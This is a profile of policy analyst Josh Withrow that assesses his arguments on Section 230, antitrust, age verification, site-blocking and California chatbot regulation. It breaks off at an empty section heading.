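# Josh Withrow: career and views of a free-market technology policy analyst

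## Education and early career, to February 2022

Josh Withrow is an American policy analyst who writes about the regulation of technology companies and mostly opposes more of it. He is a fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. His recent subjects include artificial intelligence. The page *Josh Withrow* on the site of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, lists him for a June 2026 discussion of bills in Congress to regulate chatbots.

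Several legal terms recur in his work. Antitrust is the law against monopolies and against mergers that harm competition. The consumer welfare standard is a test of business conduct based on its effects on consumers, such as changes in prices, quality and choice, not on a firm's size. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. Age verification rules require services to establish users' ages, for example with an identity document or face scan. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, according to ITIF's *Overview of Section 230* (2020).

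### From medieval studies to technology policy

Withrow took a bachelor's degree in classics and history at the University of Nebraska and a master's in medieval studies at Western Michigan University, and was heading for an academic career before he turned to politics, according to Free the People's page *Josh Withrow*. His published biographies mention no degree in law or economics, and he relies heavily on lawyers and economists whose views he shares in his policy papers.

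Withrow's first political employer was FreedomWorks, a group that campaigned for lower taxes and smaller government. According to DeSmog's *FreedomWorks*, a profile on a site hostile to the group, it formed in 2004 when Empower America merged with Citizens for a Sound Economy, which the Koch brothers had founded twenty years earlier, and it trained activists for the Tea Party movement in 2009 and 2010. As legislative affairs manager, Withrow oversaw the group's priorities in Congress, worked with allies on Capitol Hill and ran its scorecard, which rated members of Congress by their votes. He chose which votes to include and how much weight to give each one.

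He then became director of public policy at Free the People, a nonprofit that promotes libertarian ideas. Its president, Matt Kibbe, had earlier run FreedomWorks, according to WordDisk's *Matt Kibbe*. Withrow was also an associate editor at Conservative Review, a political news site.

Withrow began writing about technology in October 2016, with an article on surveillance for Conservative Review that Free the People republished. He was responding to an October 4 Reuters report, published the same week, that Yahoo had scanned all of its customers' incoming email on a government directive. No one had previously reported so broad a search of content by a company, according to the Brennan Center's *Yahoo Scanned All Incoming E-mails on Behalf of NSA* (2016).

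Withrow wrote that it is appropriate and necessary for companies to hand over data when the police have a specific court order and probable cause against someone. He also gave weight to a New York Times report that Yahoo had adapted its filter for spam, malware and child pornography to look for a digital "signature" of a state-sponsored terrorist organization. He conceded that the search was harder to fault if the signature belonged only to foreign terrorists. But he worried that the National Security Agency (NSA) could have the same filter look for something else that might appear in many Americans' email, and that secret courts with little oversight would decide whether this was legal. He wanted Congress to demand answers in 2017, when Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the suspected authority for the scan, came up for renewal. In his later writing about regulators,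 he again raised the concern that a power can look reasonable in its first use but have no clear limit afterwards.

Technology was still one of several subjects Withrow wrote about. His other posts from 2016 and early 2017, listed by Free the People, defend strong encryption and oppose wider hacking powers for the FBI, but also cover health insurance, trade and the defense budget.

Withrow returned to FreedomWorks as a senior policy analyst from about September 2019 to February 2021. Around March 2021 he became director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union, a taxpayer advocacy group, and its affiliated foundation, his first job devoted entirely to technology policy. These dates are approximate and come from The Org's *Josh Withrow*, an entry on a site that publishes company organization charts. The last post is the easiest to confirm, because Withrow cites a brief he wrote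 for the foundation dated April 20, 2021, and his final entries in the National Taxpayers Union's *Publications* list are dated February 11, 2022.

### Online speech

In August 2021 Withrow defended Section 230 in the National Taxpayers Union's *How Section 230's Liability Shield Enables Commerce Online*. Conservatives at the time blamed the law for letting platforms suppress their views, and progressives blamed it for letting platforms host hateful material. Withrow argued that the First Amendment, not Section 230, gives a website the right to choose what it carries, and that Section 230 lets judges dismiss hopeless lawsuits at the start.

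The difference matters most to small firms, and he cited figures from Engine, which had studied technology startups. The average small startup had about $55,000 a month to spend. Getting even a frivolous case dismissed early cost between $15,000 and $80,000. A case that went through discovery and trial could cost hundreds of thousands, which could bankrupt a company even if it was in the right.

Withrow argued that if a platform were liable for every customer review that a business called defamatory, it would delete whatever anyone challenged, because defending an honest bad review would cost more than the review was worth. Lawyers call this the heckler's veto. He said small sellers would suffer because strangers rely on reviews when deciding whether to buy from them. Third-party sellers accounted for 55 percent of the units sold on Amazon in 2021, and in 2018 about 73 percent of those sellers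 employed between one and five people.

The litigation costs are his best evidence, since they hold regardless of one's view of any platform's moderation. His evidence is weaker when he cites a study that found internet companies in the United States five times as likely as European ones to secure an investment above $10 million. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, co-published the study, and American and European venture capital differ in many ways besides liability law. Withrow's brief covers reviews, advertisements and moderation, but not buyers hurt by dangerous products. Consumer Reports' *Marketplace Accountability in a Digital World* (2024) describes Facebook Marketplace listings for recalled infant sleepers, a type of product linked to scores of deaths, and listings on eBay and elsewhere for dehumidifiers that posed a fire hazard. Consumer Reports argues that the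 liability shield greatly reduces the incentive to keep such goods off a site.

Withrow was open to some changes to Section 230. In September 2021, in *NTU's Views on discussion draft bills released on July 28, 2021*, Withrow and Yepez (2021) reviewed more than thirty Republican draft bills for members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. They rejected most of the proposed exceptions to Section 230, arguing that they would encourage lawsuits or excessive removal of content, and cited an earlier exception for sex trafficking, after which Craigslist closed its personals section. They accepted one exception, proposed by Representative Bob Latta, that would remove protection from companies that "purposefully" enable illegal content. For "revenge porn", they thought a new criminal offense might work better than an exception.

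The same memo contains an early version of his objection to age verification. Representative John Curtis of Utah had drafted a bill to make social media users verify their identity. Withrow and Yepez objected that it gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "blank check authority" over enforcement. They also argued that conservatives who live or work among people hostile to their views should be wary of having to identify themselves to technology companies. On the drafts about children's mental health, they warned that making companies study the harm might require them to collect data on minors more intrusively.

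In December 2021 Withrow wrote an op-ed for the conservative site Townhall, *Lawmakers Attempt to Blame Algorithms for the Problem of Us*, about the software that ranks posts in social media feeds. He compared the alarm about algorithms to earlier alarms about rock music and violent video games, and argued that ranking, like any successful product, gives people more of what they already want. He cited internal Facebook studies that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. In one, Facebook switched off ranking for 0.05 percent of its users. Engagement did not plummet, and the company earned more from advertising because people scrolled past more ads while looking for something interesting. Withrow concluded that the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill to let users turn ranking off, would solve nothing.

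The experiment is evidence against the idea that Facebook's revenue depends on ranking, at least in the short run. But it measured scrolling and advertising, while critics of ranking were worried about depression, eating disorders and violence. Withrow responded to those concerns with a poll in which most teenagers called Instagram neutral or good for them and a minority said it made them feel worse about themselves. Instagram is so large that even a minority is a great many teenagers. He granted that some people will always be vulnerable to such material, but said the problem is older than the internet. Members of Congress were still pursuing the matter in November 2025, when Curtis, by then a senator, and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona unveiled an Algorithm Accountability Act. KJZZ's *Sen. Kelly's bill would target social media algorithms that promote violence, extremism* (2025) connects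 the bill with their work against political violence after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

### Antitrust

Most of Withrow's papers for the taxpayer group concerned antitrust, which politicians in both parties then wanted to use against Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. The government normally has to prove that a merger would cause harm, but several bills would have made companies prove that it was harmless. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would have presumed that any acquisition by a company worth more than $100 billion was illegal. Even Senator Mike Lee, who wanted to write the consumer welfare standard into statute, proposed a presumption of harm if the merged company held 33 percent of its market. At 66 percent, no evidence could rebut that presumption.

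Withrow opposed all this in November 2021, in the National Taxpayers Union's *The Burden of Proof for Increased Merger Enforcement*. He argued that antitrust punishes wrongdoing, so reversing the burden of proof inverts the principle of "innocent until proven guilty". Drawing on Judge Frank Easterbrook, he also argued that courts should err on the side of permission. If a court wrongly forbids a useful practice, the precedent stands and the benefit may be lost for good, whereas if it wrongly allows a harmful one, high prices attract rivals and the damage shrinks with time. His example was Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Many observers mocked it at the time as a billion dollars spent on a company with no income, but Instagram later had more than a billion users.

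Part of this overstates how new the idea was. Courts already shift the burden in some cases. Under the approach named after the *Philadelphia National Bank* decision, they presume that a merger between direct competitors is harmful if it leaves the market highly concentrated, and the companies must then rebut the presumption. Hovenkamp and Shapiro, in the Yale Law Journal, call the presumption critical to effective enforcement and want to extend it, because the government must predict the effects of a merger that has not yet happened and can prove only so much in court. Withrow does not discuss the decision. His due process objection is strongest against Lee's 66 percent rule, which would have left companies no defense. His argument about errors holds only where rivals can enter the market easily, as he acknowledges. Yet in his Section 230 brief he had called the difficulty of growing a new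 platform to compete with Amazon or Facebook "steep," while insisting that such competition exists.

Withrow focused most on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in October 2021. It targeted self-preferencing, in which a platform favors its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. Withrow criticized the plan immediately in a National Taxpayers Union blog post, *Klobuchar's Big Tech Antitrust Broadside Aims Squarely At Consumers*, and at greater length in January 2022 in the group's *Klobuchar's Assault on Big Tech "Self-Preferencing" Ignores Economics and Consumer Welfare*.

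One of his examples was a Google search for a restaurant that puts a map from Google's own service at the top of the page, above a link to Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses. A companion bill in the House would have banned this outright because it gives Google's own product an advantage. The Senate bill would have banned it only if the preference was unfair and would "materially harm competition" on the platform. Google could have defended itself by proving, on the balance of the evidence, that the practice was justified. If it lost, the penalty could have reached 15 percent of its total U.S. revenue.

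The bill's sponsors object that Google both runs the search page and competes on it. *Klobuchar Highlights Growing Momentum for Her Bipartisan Legislation to Restore Competition Online*, from the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, describes the aim as "commonsense rules of the road" that stop large platforms from unfairly preferring their own products. In the sponsors' view, Yelp can lose customers because of where Google places it, even if its reviews are better. Yelp, Spotify and DuckDuckGo endorsed the bill.

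Withrow replied that people like having the map there, that nobody minds when grocery stores promote their own brands, and that existing law already allowed the government to sue if such a practice ever raised prices or lowered quality. He expected rivals to use complaints to the FTC as a weapon. He also thought words like "unfairly" were so vague that officials could "govern by raised eyebrow," since a company facing a fine of that size would give in even if it believed it had done nothing wrong.

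The point about vagueness is serious, and it is the same worry about open-ended power that Withrow had about the NSA. But he overstated it when he wrote that advertising a store brand "would certainly be illegal" for Amazon under either bill, having just quoted the Senate's requirement of material harm. The grocery comparison also assumes that an unhappy customer can easily go elsewhere, which is true of most grocery stores, but the central dispute is whether it is true of search. In his merger paper two months earlier, Withrow had named Google among search engines as an obvious example of a company that for a time holds "a de facto monopoly," but he argued that new inventions eventually push such companies aside.

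The Klobuchar bill would also have required interoperability, meaning that large platforms would have had to let competitors' products connect with their own. Two other bills had similar provisions, and Withrow criticized all three in February 2022 in the National Taxpayers Union's *Ham-Handed Interoperability Mandates for Big Tech Will Harm Consumers*. He agreed that shared standards, such as the internet's basic protocols, can be valuable. But he asked whether a friend's photograph would move with a user tagged in it who switched to a rival network, and who would be liable if the new company leaked the data. He wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law before requiring interoperability. He also worried about app stores, where Apple and Google screen out malicious software, because the companies would have had to meet a very high standard of proof to refuse a rival access.

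The security argument deserves close scrutiny, though not dismissal, because platforms that profit from closed systems make it too. *Equitable Interoperability*, a paper in the Yale Journal on Regulation, warns, as Withrow does, that regulators who dictate prices and product design will do damage, but it supports mandating interoperability. It argues that interoperability lowers the barriers to new companies while leaving the product mostly alone. Withrow's questions about photographs and liability would still need answers, but they bear more on how to write a mandate than on whether to have one.

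The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Klobuchar bill by 16 votes to 6. Her office later dated the vote to February 2022, but Withrow's paper of February 10 places it in January. Withrow moved to the R Street Institute in February 2022 and continued to criticize the bill there. *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (R47228)*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, cites his critique of the revised text from May 2022 among the skeptical views of interoperability. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, but the argument about self-preferencing continued. *California's War On 'Big Tech' Hits Consumers Instead* (McGarry, 2026) again compared online platforms with ordinary businesses, this time over regulation in California.

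## Competition and online speech at the R Street Institute, from 2022

The newsletter Politico Playbook announced Withrow's new job on February 16, 2022 (*Josh Withrow is joining the R Street Institute*, 2022). He became a fellow on the institute's technology and innovation team. His positions have changed little since his years at the taxpayer group, but he now spends much of his time arguing with Republicans.

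### The institute and its funding

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street in June 2012. R Street says on its *About R Street* page that it accepts no government funding, to protect its independence. The page links to its audited accounts and its tax filings back to 2012 but lists no donors, and the public copies of such filings normally omit donors' names.

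Some donors publish their grants to R Street. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American philanthropy, gave it $1.25 million for a project on how Congress works (Hewlett Foundation, *R Street Institute*, 2018). In March 2024, the foundation gave the same amount for general operations over two years (Hewlett Foundation, *R Street Institute*, 2024). R Street can spend that money on any of its programs, including technology.

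Critics have focused on corporate influence. SourceWatch's *R Street Institute*, a profile on a watchdog site, stresses the institute's ties to the American Legislative Exchange Council, through which, it argues, companies pass model bills to state legislators. A complaint closer to Withrow's subject came from WorldTribune, a conservative news site, which reported that Google had courted nearly 100 influential conservatives after bad publicity and named R Street among the groups involved. It quoted an analysis in which some of those courted "are believed to be beneficiaries of large Google donations", which leaves open whether R Street was one of them. R Street's rule against government money does not address the complaint about company money. It is fair to raise that complaint about an institute whose fellow defends Google's business practices, though it has no bearing on whether his arguments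 are sound.

### Where he publishes and testifies

Most of Withrow's commentary appears on R Street's site. He also writes op-eds for other publications, including a 2021 article for Townhall and a later one on AI for the Orange County Register. He files comments with federal agencies and has submitted testimony to committees in at least nine state legislatures. Most of the testimony concerns children's use of phones, apps and social media. He opposed a Vermont design code for services that children use (*Testimony in Opposition to S. 289*, 2024) and a Rhode Island social media bill (*Testimony in Opposition to H 5219*, 2025).

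Reporters also quote Withrow, but R Street's site can mislead readers about who wrote the articles. R Street Institute's *General Emerging Technologies*, a list of its work on that subject, puts his name on a Washington Examiner article about tariffs. Taylor Millard, a freelance journalist, wrote the article and quoted Withrow in it. The site labels the Playbook item about his appointment the same way.

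### Size and power

In 2021 and 2022 Withrow opposed antitrust bills from both parties. By 2025 Republicans who shared the suspicion of large technology companies were running the enforcement agencies, but their policy was inconsistent. That April the European Union fined Meta and Apple almost $800 million in total under its Digital Markets Act, a law that regulates dominant online platforms. President Trump had already threatened to respond to foreign fines on American companies, which the industry's defenders were calling "tech tariffs." Yet Andrew Ferguson, Trump's chairman of the FTC, had told his staff that investigating the same companies' monopoly power was among his highest priorities.

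Withrow told Millard, in the Washington Examiner's *Tech tariffs?* (2025), that officials seemed untroubled by the "cognitive dissonance" of keeping up an "antitrust grudge match against Big Tech". He was bothered more by the reasoning behind it, which he called a "fundamentally progressive idea" that private power is at least as dangerous as government power. He said the companies grew large because people liked their products, and that their scale put American firms ahead in artificial intelligence and quantum computing.

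Later in 2025, he explicitly compared populist conservatives to the left in the Washington Examiner article *Trump can make Big Tech great again*, also by Millard. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, had questioned mergers and championed enforcement against large companies. Withrow said populist conservatives shared her logic, "big is bad," and that it led them to a similar policy. The article includes some evidence for this. Under Ferguson, the FTC continued its suits against Amazon and Meta and opened new ones against Zillow and Redfin, although Ferguson had promised not to obstruct lawful mergers.

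Withrow had discussed the same alliance in October 2024 on ITIF's online panel *The Conservative Weaponization of Government Against Tech*. The other speakers came from the Cato Institute, the American Action Forum and ITIF, and none belonged to the movement under discussion. In a report of the same title published earlier that month, ITIF argued that conservatives and liberals who distrust technology companies give different reasons but propose very similar remedies, including more antitrust enforcement and more liability. It cited J.D. Vance, then a senator, who had praised Khan.

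Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, gives a conservative enforcer's reply in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* (2025). He writes that "big is bad" is an axiom among conservatives when they talk about government, and he finds it irrational that the same worry about business should be taboo. He grants that economies of scale are real, but he is concerned about how companies acquire and entrench power. A corporation cannot force anyone at gunpoint, he argues, but it can cut a person off from commerce, speech and even a bank account. He also addresses the point about popular products. A company may have become powerful through its customers' free choices, he says, but the danger lies in how it uses that power.

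Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, drew a different line between enforcement and control. In her April 2025 speech at Notre Dame, *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers First Antitrust Address*, she argued that antitrust is law enforcement, not regulation, because the government must prove a violation in court. She added that keeping markets competitive would reduce later demand for regulators. In another speech, *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks*, she said that the Google search case did not create a world in which "Big is Always Bad", and that Trump's first administration filed the case in late 2020, before Khan joined the FTC.

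So Withrow is more convincing about results than about motives. The two camps did bring or continue many of the same lawsuits, but Republicans did not simply inherit the policy from Khan, and neither Meador nor Slater holds that size alone is an offense. Distrust of private power also has precedent on the American right. Meador quotes Calvin Coolidge, a president whom advocates of small government admire, warning that under unchecked monopoly a few men would soon control the economy. Withrow's remark about popularity explains how Google or Amazon became large, but not what should happen if such a company then keeps rivals out. His earlier papers offer a better answer, that enforcers should have to show harm to consumers, which is compatible with Slater's insistence on proof in court.

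Meador later wrote that the "Khanservative narrative was dramatically overblown." ITIF quoted the phrase in *Toward a Truly “America First” Antitrust* (2025) but disagreed, describing his program as part of a dangerous overreaction in both parties.

### Device filters and app stores

The same Republicans who want tougher antitrust often want technology companies to police what children see. In February 2025 New Hampshire legislators were considering House Bill 293, which would have required every phone or tablet activated in the state to have an "obscenity filter" switched on by default. The filter would have covered browsers and search engines that the manufacturer owned or controlled. Withrow had responded to a very similar bill the year before, in *Statement on Idaho SB 1253* (2024).

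In *Testimony for New Hampshire House Judiciary Committee*, Withrow (2025) approved of the bill's aim but objected to its method. He argued that a manufacturer cannot know where a buyer will activate a phone, so one state's law would require a modified operating system on devices sold all over the country. Every adult would have to work out how to turn the filter off. The filter would also block only a few of the routes by which obscene material reaches children, but parents might trust it too much and stop looking for the better tools that private companies sell. The bill moved slowly, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, was still writing to the committee against it ahead of a subcommittee hearing that September.

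In *No, conscripting the app stores doesn’t solve the problems with age verification*, Withrow and his R Street colleague Weissmann (2025) explained that legislators had turned to app stores and parental consent because courts had repeatedly blocked laws that made social media sites check ages. They thought the new model would fail for the same practical and constitutional reasons.

Kansas Senate Bill 372, the "App Store Accountability Act," was one of these bills. It would have required app stores to verify the age of their users and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloaded an app. In written testimony of January 26, 2026, Withrow (2026), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to KS SB 372*, raised three practical objections:

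- Apple and Google would have to collect more data on everyone. Even the best software for estimating age makes errors, so many adults would end up showing a government identity document.
- A child could avoid the check by opening the same service in the phone's web browser.
- Parents would face a request for every download, whether it was a social media app or a calculator.

He proposed teaching online safety in schools and helping parents use the controls they already have. He sent similar objections to other states, including South Dakota (*Testimony in opposition to SB 180*, 2025) and Virginia (*R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA SB 237* and *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 757*, both 2026).

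The browser objection is the strongest of these, because it holds even if age checks become accurate and private. The alternative he offers is less well supported. He does not say in his New Hampshire or Kansas testimony how many parents use the existing controls, which would protect few children if most parents ignore them. The missing figure also matters to his constitutional argument, which depends on the alternatives working.

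Congress has taken up the same idea. The federal App Store Accountability Act would require Apple to verify a person's age when they create an account and to obtain parental consent for each app that a child under 16 downloads, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Goes to Washington to Fight App Store Age Verification Legislation* (2025). By March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee had advanced a bill with such checks. Every Democrat on the committee opposed it, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why App Store Age Verification Is a Strategic Mistake for the GOP* (2026), which accused Republicans of leaving their free-market roots.

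### Are age checks unconstitutional?

Withrow told both states that the courts would strike down their bills. He relied each time on *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal ban on indecent material online. The Court held that a law may not burden adults' speech if a less restrictive measure would protect children at least as well. Withrow argued that parental controls are such a measure.

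Two later Supreme Court decisions support his argument. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the Court kept a second federal law on hold. That law would have punished commercial websites that showed sexual material harmful to minors unless they screened visitors, for example by asking for a credit card. The majority thought that filters installed by parents would probably restrict speech less and might work better. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. It held that minors have their own speech rights and doubted that a state may require a parent's permission before a child can receive lawful speech. An app store law that requires parental permission for every news app and game conflicts with that reasoning.

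*Ashcroft* supports his argument less well in New Hampshire, however. The Court preferred filters as a less restrictive alternative, and House Bill 293 would have required a filter. Withrow can answer that the Court meant filters that parents choose, not ones that the state turns on for everybody. Still, an adult who turns off a filter gives up less privacy than one who uploads a driver's license.

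*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* is harder for Withrow's argument. In June 2025, between his New Hampshire and Kansas testimonies, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied a more lenient test than the one in *Reno*, one that does not require a state to choose the least restrictive means. Withrow did not mention the ruling in his Kansas testimony, and wrote that the bill "would fail this least-restrictive-means test" as if that test plainly applied.

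*Brown* may well apply, but Withrow needed to show why. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling concerned material that a state may lawfully keep from children. App stores carry mostly speech that children have a right to see, so *Brown* is the closer precedent. A recent decision also supported Withrow's position. He had opposed Texas's app store bill in *R Street Testimony Opposition to SB 2420*, and in December 2025 a federal district court blocked the resulting law in a suit brought by CCIA. The order came six months after the Supreme Court's ruling, which suggests that the ruling does not protect laws this broad. But a Texas district court does not bind judges in Kansas, and Withrow was too confident when he used the phrase "almost certainly dooms" about the Kansas bill's prospects.

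Supporters of the bills also read *Reno* differently. Thayer (2025), president of the Digital Progress Institute, which helped design the App Store Accountability Act, emphasizes the Court's finding that in 1997 online services had no effective way to learn a user's age. If an app store can now do this once, when a customer opens an account, part of the old objection no longer applies. The remaining objections are that the bills burden adults, who must identify themselves, and cover every app, not only harmful ones.

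### Site-blocking

In December 2025 Withrow wrote about two plans to make internet service providers block foreign piracy sites. *Site-blocking not the way to combat online piracy* (Mann, 2025) covered his article in the trade press. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had proposed the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act, and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had drafted the Block BEARD Act. Under either one, a copyright holder could get a federal court order against a foreign site designed mainly for piracy, and providers would then have to block access to it.

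In the R Street Institute's *ISP site blocking is not the way to combat online piracy* (2025), Withrow conceded that both proposals were much narrower than the bills that had provoked an internet blackout in protest more than a decade earlier. His main objection was technical. An order may name an IP address, the number that identifies a server, and many unrelated websites can share one address. The owners of those sites would usually not be in court, because only the copyright holder would present evidence. Pirates can soon move to a new address, so judges would also need to approve further blocks quickly, with even less chance to catch mistakes. He cited a study of Italy's system that found dozens of lawful sites blocked. He concluded that blocking should be a last resort and that the law should go after the pirates themselves.

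That last recommendation is the weak one. Madigan (2026), in *America Is the Last Holdout on Site Blocking*, observes that the operators are typically anonymous and live in countries that American courts cannot reach, which is why copyright owners want blocking. ITIF, whose panel Withrow had joined to defend technology companies, disagrees with him here. In an ITIF paper, *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites*, Balbontin (2025) argues that blocking in other countries has increased legal viewing without harming lawful business or free expression. The Italian errors are evidence against the claim that blocking does no such harm, though they may reflect Italy's procedures more than court-ordered blocking in general.

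Withrow also relied on a study by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, to warn that blocking could fragment the internet. The infrastructure lobby commissioned two reports with similar warnings, which the Copyright Alliance's *When Tech Giants Cry Wolf* dismisses as stale and false. Both sides have money at stake, so the record of wrongly blocked sites is better evidence than their predictions.

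Lofgren and Tillis have since begun combining their bills, and PYMNTS reported that the new version would also cover large DNS providers, which translate web addresses into IP addresses. DNS blocking can target one web address without affecting other sites on the same server, so it could ease Withrow's main technical objection if courts used it instead of IP blocking. Opponents see the new version as an expansion. Butler, who leads a coalition of libraries, startups and civil liberties groups, was still fighting several such bills in July 2026 (*Site Blocking Would Break More Than Piracy*, 2026).

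### Scam advertisements and Section 230

On November 30, 2026, Withrow again defended Section 230, this time in comments to the FTC. The FTC was considering a broader rule against scammers who impersonate government agencies and businesses, and had asked for comments before drafting it. These scams cost American consumers billions of dollars a year. In *R Street Institute Comments to FTC on ANPRM Impersonation*, Withrow (2026) agreed that they also damage trust in genuine messages. He called pursuing the scammers a valid use of the FTC's consumer protection power and applauded the effort.

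Withrow objected to one part of the plan, in which, as he described it, the FTC suggested that Section 230 protects a platform only for "merely hosting" other people's content, so a platform whose software recommends a fraudulent advertisement could be liable for it. He replied that the law refers to services that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and that courts have generally applied the protection to ranking and recommendation, including of advertisements. The quoted words come from the statute's definition of the services it covers, not from the clause that grants the protection, but they still support his argument, because it would be odd for Congress to define a protected service by these activities and then withdraw the protection when the service performs them.

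He then turned to *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which he said underlies much of the FTC's theory. In that case, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit allowed the suit to go ahead. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated a platform's choices about what to display as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit concluded that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, it is not someone else's content and Section 230 does not cover it.

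Withrow called this a "bizarre reading". He wrote that *Moody* did not interpret Section 230 and that the Third Circuit's majority admitted it was departing from nearly every earlier ruling. In his view, *Moody* strengthened the platforms' First Amendment right to make editorial decisions, and he repeated his 2021 argument that Section 230 makes that right usable in practice.

He has the stronger argument on the statute. A scammer's advertisement is still the scammer's words after a platform ranks it. Newspapers also select what they print, and Congress chose not to give websites the same legal position as newspapers. But he reads *Moody* too broadly when he applies it to algorithmic recommendations in general. The Supreme Court expressly left aside feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and much targeted advertising may work that way. The First Amendment also doesn't protect fraud,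 so his description of Section 230 as a shield for free speech fits scam advertisements less well than it fits reviews or political posts. And platforms earn money from the scams they display, which gives them less reason to look for them.

The FTC had also asked about ordinary posts, such as fake LinkedIn or Facebook profiles that make a scam look credible. Withrow thought it was even clearer in these cases that the scammer is liable and the host is not. If the agency writes a rule, he wants it to specify which practices, if any, would count as aiding and abetting scammers. That standard is close to the exception he had accepted in 2021 for companies that "purposefully" enable illegal content. It would cover a platform that knowingly helped a scammer, but whether it would cover one that kept running advertisements after repeated complaints would depend on how the FTC defined aiding and abetting.

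## AI enters his work: chatbots and minors, 2025-2026

Withrow came to artificial intelligence late, mostly through his work on children and online speech. His R Street Institute biography describes his field as antitrust and other regulation of the technology sector and does not mention AI. The leading scholars on R Street's *Artificial Intelligence* page are his colleagues Adam Thierer, Mark Dalton and Chris McIsaac. Withrow mentioned AI in passing in the spring of 2025, as a field in which American companies benefit from their size.

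Withrow published what may be his first article mainly about AI in November 2025, nine months after his New Hampshire testimony on phone filters. It ran in the Orange County Register on November 10, and R Street Institute lists it in its *Commentary* section under both artificial intelligence and online content policy. The article opens with chatbots and minors, which suggests that child safety led him to the subject. But more than half of it is about AI regulation in general, where he worries, as he had about antitrust, that the government will make American companies lose their lead.

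Chatbots are a harder case for Withrow than social media. In 2021 he argued that feed algorithms only give people more of what they already want, and his defense of Section 230 assumed that users rather than companies write the harmful material. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its operator can't easily say the words are somebody else's. He does not invoke Section 230 in the article.

### The California veto

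The article, *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*, was a response to Governor Gavin Newsom's October 2025 veto of Assembly Bill 1064. The bill would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). That behavior included encouraging a child toward self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsday reported that Newsom vetoed the bill hours after signing a milder chatbot law, Senate Bill 243.

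Withrow accepted that chatbots had created new safety problems and that some conversations with minors had ended tragically. But he called the bill an "overly broad, knee-jerk regulatory response" that could wipe out good uses of a new technology to stop a specific harm. He quoted Newsom's warning that the restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors, and agreed with the governor that young people cannot prepare for a world full of AI if the state keeps them from using it.

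The bill's breadth depends on what "foreseeably" means. A language model can produce an almost unlimited range of replies, and its developer knows that safeguards sometimes fail. On a strict reading, no company could promise that its chatbot was incapable of encouraging self-harm, so the safe course would be to turn minors away. That is a good reason to worry about the bill, and a better one than Withrow gave, since he never mentioned the foreseeability test. He also said the bill covered generative AI platforms in general, although the state senate had narrowed it to companion chatbots. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it targeted features such as erotica and addictive engagement and would still have allowed educational tools.

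Withrow credited Newsom with "welcome regulatory humility". Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* described the governor less favorably, as largely siding with technology groups that had lobbied hard. Both accounts could be true, because the lobbyists could have been right about the wording.

Withrow's praise did not extend to the bills Newsom signed. He feared that many smaller laws could together bring about the "death of AI innovation by a thousand cuts", and he named several:

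- Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, which he said included mandatory age verification and so endangered free speech and data security for users of all ages.
- Senate Bill 53, on the most advanced AI models, which he said gave state agencies broad authority to decide for themselves whether new products are safe.
- Further laws on algorithmic pricing and on content made with generative AI, which he called problematic without saying how.

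He was wrong about the first. *SB 1119* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists no duty to check users' ages under SB 243. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Withrow may have been thinking of Assembly Bill 1043, a separate law on age signals that the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) placed beside SB 243 in its October 13 list of signed bills. Even that law relies on the age entered when someone sets up a device, not on an identity document.

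The mistake matters because Withrow himself says good regulation should address "specific, concrete risks that are discovered along the way". A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is such a risk, and SB 243 is a fairly narrow response to it. The article's only argument against the law is about age verification. His account of SB 53 is also misleading. That law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and they do not need a state agency's approval before releasing a model.

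His larger complaint was that California could set AI policy for the whole country. Technology companies seldom build a separate product for one state, so in practice a California law governs AI products everywhere unless federal law overrides it. He wrote that with Congress deadlocked, the pace of American AI development, and therefore the race against China, depended on a California legislature with a "voracious desire to regulate" and a governor who only sometimes used his veto. He wanted Congress to pass a light regulatory framework that preempted most state regulation of AI.

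### What California did next

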